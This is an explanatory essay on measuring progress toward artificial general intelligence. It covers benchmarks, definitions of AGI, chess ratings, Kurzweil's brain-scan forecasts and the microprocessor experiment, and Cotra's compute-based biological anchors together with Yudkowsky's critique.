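# Measuring Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence: The Candidate Proxies and Their Problems

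## What a measure of progress toward general AI would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the broad range of cognitive tasks, rather than at a single task such as playing chess. Several companies have said that they intend to build it, and governments and investors would like to know how close those companies are. Nobody can measure this directly, so forecasters rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. Candidates include the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of the companies that sell AI. Researchers used proxies in a similar way before the current wave of AI, as when neuroscientists treated the accuracy of brain scans as a sign of how well they understood the brain.

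The most familiar proxy is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. A benchmark is valid to the degree that it measures what people say it measures. A person who passes the bar exam can probably also read a contract and follow an argument in court, because in people these abilities tend to come together. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the same score does not justify the same inference about a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains that a test of reasoning, for example, can mislead if its questions also require other abilities or if they appeared in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

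### A disputed end point

Measuring progress toward AGI requires a definition of AGI, and the field has never agreed on one. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in a paper that came out of work on international security, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. He meant machines at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge and to serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, rejects performance as the measure and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills on tasks it has not seen before.

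These definitions require different measurements. A system that could do most paid work, but only after enormous amounts of practice on every job, would satisfy OpenAI's wording and might do badly by Chollet's. A quick learner with no work experience might do well by Chollet's definition but would not meet OpenAI's. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, current systems met only the one based on task performance. They did not meet three others, and the economic family was left undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Because a single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, the exercise illustrates the disagreement but cannot settle how wide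 it is.

More capable systems have not ended the argument. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article of September 2026, found that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has not arrived by others. He attributes part of the disagreement to people confusing how general a system is with how good it is. The first large language models, for example, were general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Some researchers have tried to settle the question by attaching a scoring method to their definition, as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does, but others need not accept the definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, also from September 2026, states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

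### Muehlhauser's two conditions

Suppose everyone did settle on one definition. A proxy for it would still have to earn its place, and Luke Muehlhauser set out the terms in 2013, in an essay on AI forecasting for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A useful measure would have to meet two conditions:

- (a) it moves predictably enough to extrapolate;
- (b) some level of it reliably implies that AGI has arrived.

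Muehlhauser had a good reason to want such a measure, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected pundits' political predictions over many years and found that simple trend extrapolation was hard to beat. But Muehlhauser knew of no measure for which anyone had made the case that it met both requirements.

Computing hardware was the obvious candidate. Computing power per dollar had grown steadily for decades, and the writer Vernor Vinge based his 1993 forecast of AI on such trends. In a 2003 reprint, Vinge acknowledged that the hardware might be sufficient while the software problem remained unsolved. Chess shows how much the hardware needed for a task can depend on the software. IBM's Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and the program Deep Junior did so in 2003 with a hundredth of that.

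Software looks more promising, since software has to perform the tasks. Some forecasters had asked what share of human abilities programs could already match, and how fast that share was growing. Muehlhauser objected that nobody knows how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters. For example, a program that has mastered language but cannot cross a room scores about 95% if language is split into twenty skills and movement counts as one, and about 5% if the split is reversed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the same objection to the phrase "human-level", which has no agreed set of tasks or way to combine them.

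Muehlhauser's remaining reason was that software advances in fits and starts. He compared it to mathematics. In the early 1920s, David Hilbert is said to have told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none would see a proof that a certain number is transcendental. The transcendence proof came within a few years, Fermat's theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote. If progress toward AGI depends on insights of that sort, fitting a smooth curve to past achievements does little to predict the date of the next one. Muehlhauser allowed that computer chess might be an exception.

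### What happened with chess

Chess programs have Elo ratings, as human players do. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) explains that the rating is calculated from game results, and that a higher rating means a better chance of winning. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, charted a steady climb from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, though the research group AI Impacts later could not trace the source of his figures. Better records exist from 1984 onwards, when a Swedish association began rating programs by playing them against one another in thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump in those ratings between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years, and part of it came from a change in the test hardware.

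So chess strength met condition (a), about as well as anything in AI ever has. Experts nonetheless had trouble with it. In 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Five years later the chess master David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. The event came in 1997. MIRI's essay gives the spread of the 43 answers:

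| Answer | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 to 1995 | 13 |
| 1997 | 1 |
| 1998 to 2056 | 28 |
| Never | 1 |

Eleven of the twenty-eight who guessed too late chose 2010 or beyond. Muehlhauser contrasts them with Ray Kurzweil, who extended the trend line in 1990 and was almost exactly right. The contrast is fair, but it slightly overstates the advantage of extending the trend line. Edwards (1993), in a newsgroup thread, quoted a summary of what appears to be the same survey, with a median answer of about 2000, which was only about three years off. Individual guesses varied widely. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who went on to build Deep Blue, said 1994, and Levy himself said 2014.

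Even in chess, it is hard to say exactly when machines overtook humans. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, but winning one match does not make a machine the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that the best program did not overtake the best human in the Swedish ratings until 2006.

Chess failed condition (b) because the winning machine did not have general intelligence. Claude Shannon, one of the founders of the field, had hoped in 1949 that chess would serve as a wedge for attacking problems of greater significance. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay on Steve Newman's blog Second Thoughts, explains that this expectation was understandable because the only chess players anybody knew were people, who are generally intelligent. Moravec credits the programs' success to a handful of good ideas and, above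 all, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that the machines could explore. Searching a finite list of legal moves is of little help with a task that has no such list. Disappointment with chess helped popularize the term AGI, which Mitchell told Scientific American caught on among researchers who thought that projects such as Deep Blue had lost sight of the broader goal.

The same thing happened with Go, a game that had resisted the methods that worked for chess. The rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, rose steeply in the few years before 2017. AlphaGo reached superhuman play quickly, but it played only Go, so its fast climb was not a sign of general intelligence. A successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, but all three are board games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

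A low score on such a measure still counts against a claim of AGI, even where a high score does little to support it. A system that cannot learn to play decent chess, for example, lacks something that people have.

### What the steps on a scale mean

Condition (a) has its own problem, because whether a trend looks regular depends on the scale. An ordinal scale ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal gains. Elo behaves like an interval scale for predicting results. In the usual form of Elo, a player who leads by *d* points should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, so a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76% whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. But 200 points do not necessarily mark the same gain in understanding at both levels, let alone in intelligence.

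Equal gains in the percentage of questions a model answers correctly are less likely to reflect equal gains in ability. Imagine a test with eighty easy questions and twenty very hard ones. A modest improvement might raise a model's score from 10% to 80%, and a much larger one might then add only five points. On a chart, progress would appear to slow because of the mix of questions.

Extrapolating from scores requires the spacing between them to be meaningful, as well as their order. Suppose three systems, a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30, and the goal is 50. A straight line reaches the goal in year five. If the scores only rank the systems, squaring them is equally legitimate because it preserves their order. The scores become 100, 400 and 900, the goal becomes 2,500, and a straight line from the first system to the third reaches it in year seven. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to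 prefer one spacing over the other, and the fact that a chart already uses one is a weak reason.

### Speed and distance

Even a well-behaved scale measures only how fast AI is improving, not how far it is from AGI. Newman made this point in late 2024 in another essay, *AI is Racing Forward*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement would expect AGI by 2026 or 2027, and critics had replied that progress was stalling. Newman thought both sides were arguing about speed and leaving out distance. He compared AI progress to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which has a long trip ahead even though it moves fast.

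Newman argues that the distance to general AI is hard to see because people test AI on tasks that are easy to test. These tasks need little outside context and have clear right answers, and they are also the easiest to train on. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event, until somebody notices that it has never entered one with an opponent or a teammate. He also argues in his earlier essay that solving part of a problem often reveals more of it. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to put them on real streets before learning that people would disable them by placing traffic cones on the bonnet.

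Newman's argument does not fully support his conclusion that AGI was not near. One reader commented beneath the essay that hidden distance makes timelines hard to predict but is no reason to think they are long. Another objected that several of Newman's examples, such as reminiscing with an old friend, depended on access to information rather than intelligence. The examples also describe AI only as it was in 2024. It remains true that the time until AGI arrives is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress, and a chart of past scores gives only the speed.

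Optimists can partly reply that when a measure grows exponentially, large errors about the threshold produce small errors about when it will be reached. If the measure doubles every year, a threshold at 100 times today's level is a little under seven years away, and one at 10,000 times is a little over thirteen. Being wrong about the threshold by a factor of 100 therefore changes the estimated date by less than seven years. But the reply assumes that the doubling continues. It also assumes condition (b), that some level of the measure corresponds to AGI, which is not true of chess ratings, however high they go.

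### When the measure becomes the target

A proxy that passes every test so far can still become less reliable with use. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy works because it usually moves together with the thing of interest. Once money or prestige depends on the proxy, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not improve the thing of interest.

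Chess fits this pattern too. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM wanted the recognition that would follow a win over the world champion. It built a specialised chess computer, Deep Blue. The machine legitimately played at that level, but the old link between playing chess well and being able to do other things no longer held.

AI benchmarks face the same pressure, with more money behind it. Burnell and colleagues recommend that test designers keep their questions private and have an independent party check the results. Both steps help against contamination, but they do less against a developer who builds a system for a particular type of test. IBM, for example, built Deep Blue to play chess without knowing Kasparov's moves in advance.

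## Brain-scan accuracy as a measure of progress in neuroscience

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted almost exactly when a computer would beat the world chess champion by extending a trend line, and he used the same method on the brain. Brain scanners and microscopes were improving exponentially, and he expected scientists' understanding of the brain to improve with them. His critics mostly accepted the trend in the instruments but rejected his conclusion, because they doubted that the accuracy and volume of brain scans were a good proxy for understanding of the brain.

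### From scanners to software

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepted that human-level intelligence would require the right software as well as fast hardware. He thought the most promising way to get that software was to reverse-engineer the human brain, which meant recording its structure in fine detail. Researchers could already examine a frozen brain one thin slice at a time, though slowly. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University planned to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, close to what Kurzweil thought was needed. MRI machines, which work from outside the skull, were getting sharper with each generation. Kurzweil expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from close up.

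Better recordings bring better understanding only if scientists can interpret them about as fast as they collect them. Kurzweil believed they could, and wrote that reverse engineering ran "only slightly behind" the supply of data. His main example was Lloyd Watts, who had built a software model of part of the human hearing system from what biologists knew about its cells and their connections. When Kurzweil discussed the model again a year later, in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), it covered about fifteen brain regions, could pick out a single voice against background noise, and performed much like human listeners on hearing tests. He called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the whole brain within twenty-five years, by 2027.

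Watts's model is good evidence that scientists can sometimes turn biological data into a working simulation. But one example does not establish how quickly understanding follows data in general, and hearing is a favourable case, because an experimenter controls the sound that goes in and has a fair idea of what the system is for. The biologist Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, complained that Kurzweil's only reason for naming a date was a general appeal to exponential growth.

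### Why the method worked for the genome

Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project, which had fifteen years to read the sequence of human DNA. As he tells it, the project had read only 1% by the halfway point, and sceptics concluded that it would fail. At a constant pace, the remaining 99% would have taken more than seven centuries. But the amount was doubling every year, so seven more years would be enough:

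1% × 2^7 = 128%

The Human Genome Project announced in 2003 that it had finished. Kurzweil's calculation works because the goal and the progress toward it are both measured in letters of DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, and a forecaster who knows that total, the number sequenced so far and the rate of growth can work out a finishing date. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not piece together, but researchers could say how large this gap was even before they filled it in 2022.

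Scanner resolution is measured in nanometres, so if it doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster can work out when scanners will be able to show every connection between neurons. Nobody can use the same calculation to predict when we will understand the brain, because no resolution, however fine, is itself an explanation of memory.

Kurzweil offered something like a total by estimating how much information the brain's initial design contains. He reasoned in 2001 that the design has to fit inside the genome and, without the repetition, comes to roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word. In 2002 he put it at 12 million. Either figure would make the design fairly small. But the length of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what the design does. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2002 that scientists had most of the genome's raw data but still needed to understand it.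 Biologists have had nearly all of those bytes since 2003.

### Collecting data and gaining insight

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, made the best-known statement of this objection in *The Singularity is Far* (2011). He agreed with Kurzweil that data about the brain were accumulating exponentially and that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system. But he thought Kurzweil had confused collecting data with gaining insight, and that insight was growing along a "stubbornly linear" path.

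Linden's evidence came largely from genetics. Biologists had learned from sequencing that gene duplication is more common than they had thought, and that humans have fewer genes than expected, with more complicated regulation. He considered these findings useful but far from revolutionary. Nobody worked out from the finished genome how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. The discoveries that did change the field, such as how chemical tags on DNA silence genes, came slowly and from small laboratories. He also described the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, as a wonderful tool that had produced few sudden insights.

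He also doubted that scanners would keep improving at the same rate. Kurzweil's robots would be seven microns across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body, and they would have to push through tissue with only tiny gaps between its cells. So even the part of the argument that resembles the genome project depended on a machine nobody had built.

Later the same year Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves gave a reason why insight might lag behind data, which they called the complexity brake. In the central passage, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. Evolution has shaped each brain circuit separately, so closer inspection keeps revealing more variation. *Existential risk from AI* quotes further extracts, in which they add that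 important scientific ideas arrive irregularly and unpredictably.

Because of the complexity brake, knowledge of the brain could grow exponentially, as Kurzweil maintained, without raising the percentage of the brain that scientists understand. If scientists doubled what they know every decade, but their discoveries also showed that there was twice as much to know as they had thought, that percentage would stay the same.

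### How much is left to understand

The economist Robin Hanson also thought Kurzweil too optimistic, but he found a weakness in Linden's reply. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that anyone who says progress is linear and too slow to finish by 2040 must have a rough idea of how far along the field is and how fast it is moving. For example, if neuroscience is 20% of the way there and gains 5 percentage points a decade, it needs another 160 years. Hanson asked Linden for his own numbers.

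This criticism is fair, because a claim of linear progress requires a scale just as much as a claim of exponential progress does, and Linden had supplied neither a scale nor a position on it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* raises the same difficulty about Allen and Greaves. Their evidence is qualitative, and knowing that progress is slow and the goal distant is not enough to determine whether the field will reach it by a given date. Still, the lack of a scale weakens Kurzweil's case more than his critics', since he named dates.

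In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018), Tal Yarkoni, a psychologist who worked with brain imaging, supposed for the sake of argument that scientists know 0.1% of everything there is to know about the brain. To learn the rest in 200 years, they would need to increase their knowledge a thousandfold, or about 3.5% a year, which he thought quite achievable. If knowledge doubled every year, as Kurzweil's sequencing data did, the same increase would take only ten years. Nobody has the measurements to show which rate is right.

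Yarkoni's larger worry was that neuroscientists would not notice when they had finished explaining the brain. No one person could hold all the facts in their head, so neuroscientists would still feel that they did not understand the brain and would keep asking questions that had already been answered. He thought this was already happening with the default mode network, a group of brain regions that become more active when people think about whatever they like. Researchers know fairly well which kinds of thinking go with that activity, including remembering one's own past and imagining the future, but most would still say they don't understand what the network does. Yarkoni thinks that they either already know the answer or are asking a question that has none. If experts who share the same facts can disagree about whether they understand something, no level of scanner accuracy can reliably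 show that they do.

### The microprocessor experiment

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording had shared some of the optimism about instruments. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), he suggested that molecular biology might advance even faster than computer speeds and give researchers much better ways to get data out of the brain. He expected the difficulty to move from obtaining data to interpreting it. A few years later, he and Eric Jonas found a way to gauge how hard that interpretation might be.

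In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely, as if it were an animal's brain. The chip dates from the era of the Apple I and the Atari games console. Another team had already removed its casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting map was accurate enough to simulate the chip, so Jonas and Kording had the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the animal's behaviours.

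They began with a method neuroscientists have long used, which is to damage one part and see what stops working. They jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
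| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the result.) The 186 transistors carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needs while starting up and another does not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that they specialise in Donkey Kong or in Space Invaders.

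The other methods produced results that looked just as convincing. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of how regions influence each other got some connections right but missed the influence of the accumulator, where the chip keeps intermediate results, on its other registers during Pitfall.

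The most ambitious analysis covered all the transistors at once and reduced their activity to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they do not explain how it computes. None of the methods recovered the explanation an engineering student would give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, with separate circuits for each step.

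Jonas and Kording concede that brains differ from chips in many ways, and that they studied only three games, all during startup. They also used fairly standard methods, and newer ones might do better. But unlike arguments about the brain, their experiment pairs perfect data with a known right answer. The measurements could not have been more accurate, yet the people analyzing them remained well short of understanding the chip. *A dynamical perspective*, a later paper on how single cells regulate their genes, compares the state of its field with the one Jonas and Kording describe.

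The result also complicates the case against Kurzweil. Allen and Greaves had contrasted the brain's individually shaped circuits with a computer's identical transistors. The methods failed on the 6502 even though it has only one type of transistor, so the brain's variety cannot be the whole explanation for slow progress. The methods are partly at fault, and people can improve them. Jonas and Kording suggest, for instance, making the chip repeat a single operation while researchers disable its parts, or starting from a theory that it has circuits for addition and looking for them. Better methods could speed up understanding without any change in the scanners, and the scanners' trend line would not predict such an advance.

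### Copying a brain without understanding it

Some of Linden's readers thought that he had set the wrong goal. Hanson argued that copying a brain into a computer, which he called emulation, doesn't require solving the mysteries of consciousness and decision that Linden had written about. He thought it would be enough to know how each type of cell turns its inputs into outputs and how its internal state changes along the way. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, compared this to riding a bicycle, which people do without knowing the physics.

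This reply strengthens the case for scan accuracy as a proxy. A brain has a definite number of cells and connections, so a project to record them all has a countable end point, as the genome project did. Kurzweil had also allowed for this reply by distinguishing between scanning a brain to understand it and scanning one to "download" it. The microprocessor experiment offers some support too, since the map of the chip let a computer run Donkey Kong even though the neuroscientists' methods could not explain how the chip ran it.

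But that simulation worked because engineers knew exactly what a transistor does. Allen and Greaves had foreseen the problem. In a passage in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they point out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, which also depends on how the parts work together. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) answered that scanners might come to record activity as well as structure, and gave functional MRI as an example. Functional MRI is a weak example, because it tracks changes in blood supply and averages over very large numbers of neurons. But his general point stands, and researchers have tested it in animals with small brains.

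Biologists published the nearly complete wiring of a roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in 1986. The worm has 302 neurons, fewer than a tenth as many as the chip has transistors. The map helped researchers work out which neurons make the worm back away from a touch, but it did not let them predict how activity spreads through the whole network. In 2023 a team at Princeton reported stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded. The signals did not travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that drift between cells, outside the mapped connections. OpenWorm, a project started in 2011 to simulate the entire animal, has not reproduced its full range of behaviour.

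The fruit fly gave more encouraging results. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Researchers at Berkeley turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. For this short path from sensation to movement, the wiring and a crude model of the cell were enough to make useful predictions. The simulation left out hormones and other slow chemical signals, and it did not learn, so it could not predict how hunger or experience would change the fly's behavior.

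A map of a cubic millimetre of the mouse visual cortex followed in 2025, containing around 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. The MICrONS consortium, which made the map, had also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. An artificial neural network trained on recordings of this kind could predict how neurons would respond to videos outside its training data. Its predictions were based on the recorded activity rather than the wiring. The network is itself hard to interpret, which is roughly what Cannon had in mind, at least for one small region doing one kind of task.

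### The comparison with AGI

Forecasts of AGI often follow the same reasoning as Kurzweil's forecast about the brain. Computing power corresponds to scanner accuracy, since engineers can measure both and both improve steadily as long as people pay to improve them. Test scores correspond to scan data, since both are countable results of that investment. General ability corresponds to understanding of the brain, since people actually care about both but have no agreed unit for either.

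A sharper brain scanner reliably produces more data, but the extra data does not always improve understanding of the brain. Similarly, a forecaster may show that more computing power raises AI test scores without showing whether higher scores bring general ability. The extreme case in neuroscience is the 6502 microprocessor, for which researchers had complete data but gained little understanding. The AI equivalent would be a system that gets full marks on every existing test but fails at ordinary work the tests did not cover.

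The comparison between scan data and computing power fails in one important respect, which favours those who expect AGI soon. Scan data don't contribute to understanding until a person interprets them, whereas computing power can be used directly in training, which can produce abilities that nobody designed and nobody can fully explain. Allen and Greaves wrote that the software for superhuman machines would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but language models have since learned to write essays and working programs without it. Jonas and Kording observed in 2017 that the more complex artificial neural networks remained opaque even though researchers can inspect every part of them, yet the networks have kept improving. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, goes further and rejects all arguments that infer a long wait for AGI from the brain's complexity or mystery.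 Allen and Greaves's example of a bird can also support his view, because engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird.

General ability is also easier to test than understanding. Anyone with access to an AI system can give it an unfamiliar task and see whether it succeeds, without knowing how the system works. There are a few similar tests of understanding. Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's proposal that people understand a device once they can repair a broken one, and suggest that scientists would understand a brain region once they could replace it with an artificial part. For most of the brain, nobody can attempt either test.

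Performance on one new task measures only the ability to do that task, and an examiner who adds more tasks faces Muehlhauser's problem of which abilities to count. Psychologists summarise the correlations among people's abilities as a single factor of general intelligence, which Yarkoni regards as a statistical abstraction. Many unrelated mechanisms that each help a little on many tests would produce the same correlations. If he is right, no single quantity explains people's scores, and an examiner has even less reason to expect one to explain a machine's.

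## Training compute and comparisons with the brain's computing power

Engineers measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. This lets forecasters compare a machine from 1980 with one from today. An AI model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Training compute grows for partly predictable reasons, such as cheaper chips and data centres already under construction, so it comes closer than most measures to meeting Muehlhauser's condition (a). Condition (b) requires somebody to say how much compute would be enough for AGI. Many forecasters have tried to work this out from the human brain, because it already has general intelligence.

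### Early estimates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^13 operations per second. He worked out how much computation it would take to do the job of the retina, which scientists understood better than the rest of the brain, and scaled the answer up. Moravec now has a reputation for predicting human-level AI by 2010, and *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents him that way. His own wording, which readers quote beneath the essay, was more careful. He wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The readers disagree about whether he also expected intelligent machines by about that time, or only the hardware to run them.

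The supercomputer arrived on schedule, in 2008. Kurzweil, who also argued from brain scans, estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2023. His estimate is 2,000 times Moravec's, but if computing power doubles every eighteen months, computers would reach it only about sixteen years later.

The larger problem was that Moravec's figure covers only the computation needed to run a finished mind, not to produce one. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples, and training one takes far more computation than using it. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a Japanese supercomputer that could already perform 10^17 operations per second, ten thousand times what Moravec thought a mind required. By the post's lowest estimate, that machine would have needed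 about 300,000 years to train a neural network comparable to the brain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the cost of training transformative AI (TAI). Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. She defined TAI as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, enough to raise world economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. Because this definition is based on economic effect, TAI need not be the same as AGI, although Cotra's method assumes that such a system would be roughly as capable as a person.

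Cotra began with a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who thought that the brain probably performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal about once a second. Counting each signal as roughly one FLOP gives 10^15 FLOP per second, in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Cotra multiplied this by ten, to 10^16, because she expected AI to use computation somewhat less efficiently than the brain.

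The next step was to estimate how many parameters such a model would have. Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Judging by the networks of 2020, Cotra settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She could then calculate the training requirement:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per second of experience, and *P* is the number of parameters. *H* is the horizon, which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. The rest of the formula gives the number of trials of that length. Cotra estimated *K* and α from earlier AI systems. α is about 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many trials.

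Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at once, while someone who starts a company may wait years for it. However, long tasks don't always need long horizons. In his summary *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, gives the example of an essay, which a model might write by repeatedly producing a good next sentence. Cotra's median requirement ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10^16 FLOP per second, that amounts to roughly thirty million to three hundred trillion years of experience.

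Cotra also tried three approaches that do not depend on the horizon in the same way. The first counted the computation in a human childhood, which is 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP in all. That is only about ten times what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed in 2020. Cotra thought it far too low, since a company would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little compute, and she centred this estimate about a thousand times higher. The second, at the other extreme, added up the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She treated the average animal as a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at any moment, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP. The third treated the human genome as if it were the model's parameters.

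These are the six "anchors", with the weight that Cotra gave to each. The compute figures are Astral Codex Ten's rounded versions.

| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
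| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that even the evolution figure was too low.

To turn a requirement into a date, she compared it with what a company could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then to double every two years. *Draft report on AI timelines* gives the upper limit on that spending as 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the falling cost meets the rising budget. Combining all the anchors, Cotra found a 10% chance of this by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost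 80% by 2100. (Karnofsky's summary has slightly later dates for the first two.)

The result looked robust to changes in its assumptions. When Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth and slowed economic growth, among other changes, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought it was unsound to forecast AGI from any biological quantity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that this would be absurd because they know that brains and chips use energy very differently. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, but he saw no reason to expect the two to be any more alike in that respect.

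He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the available computing power but have no chart of the other two. An estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't supply either one, because it describes what evolution needed, and evolution works without any such knowledge.

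He also thought Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms improve. He calculated that her rate of improvement implied AI had become only about fifty times more efficient since 2006. If so, researchers could have reproduced any 2021 achievement with 2006 techniques and fifty times as much computing power, which he considered plainly false. New methods had made things possible that the old ones could not do on any realistic budget. He expected more such breakthroughs, and therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

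Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the forecast estimated when it would become affordable to build AGI by training an enormous network with 2020-style methods, without assuming that anyone would build it that way. If someone found a cheaper method first, AGI would come earlier, so the estimate was a soft upper limit on the date. He also said that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI had steadily improved as its power use rose, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at insect-like levels of power. He thought that AI progress had roughly this relationship with computation.

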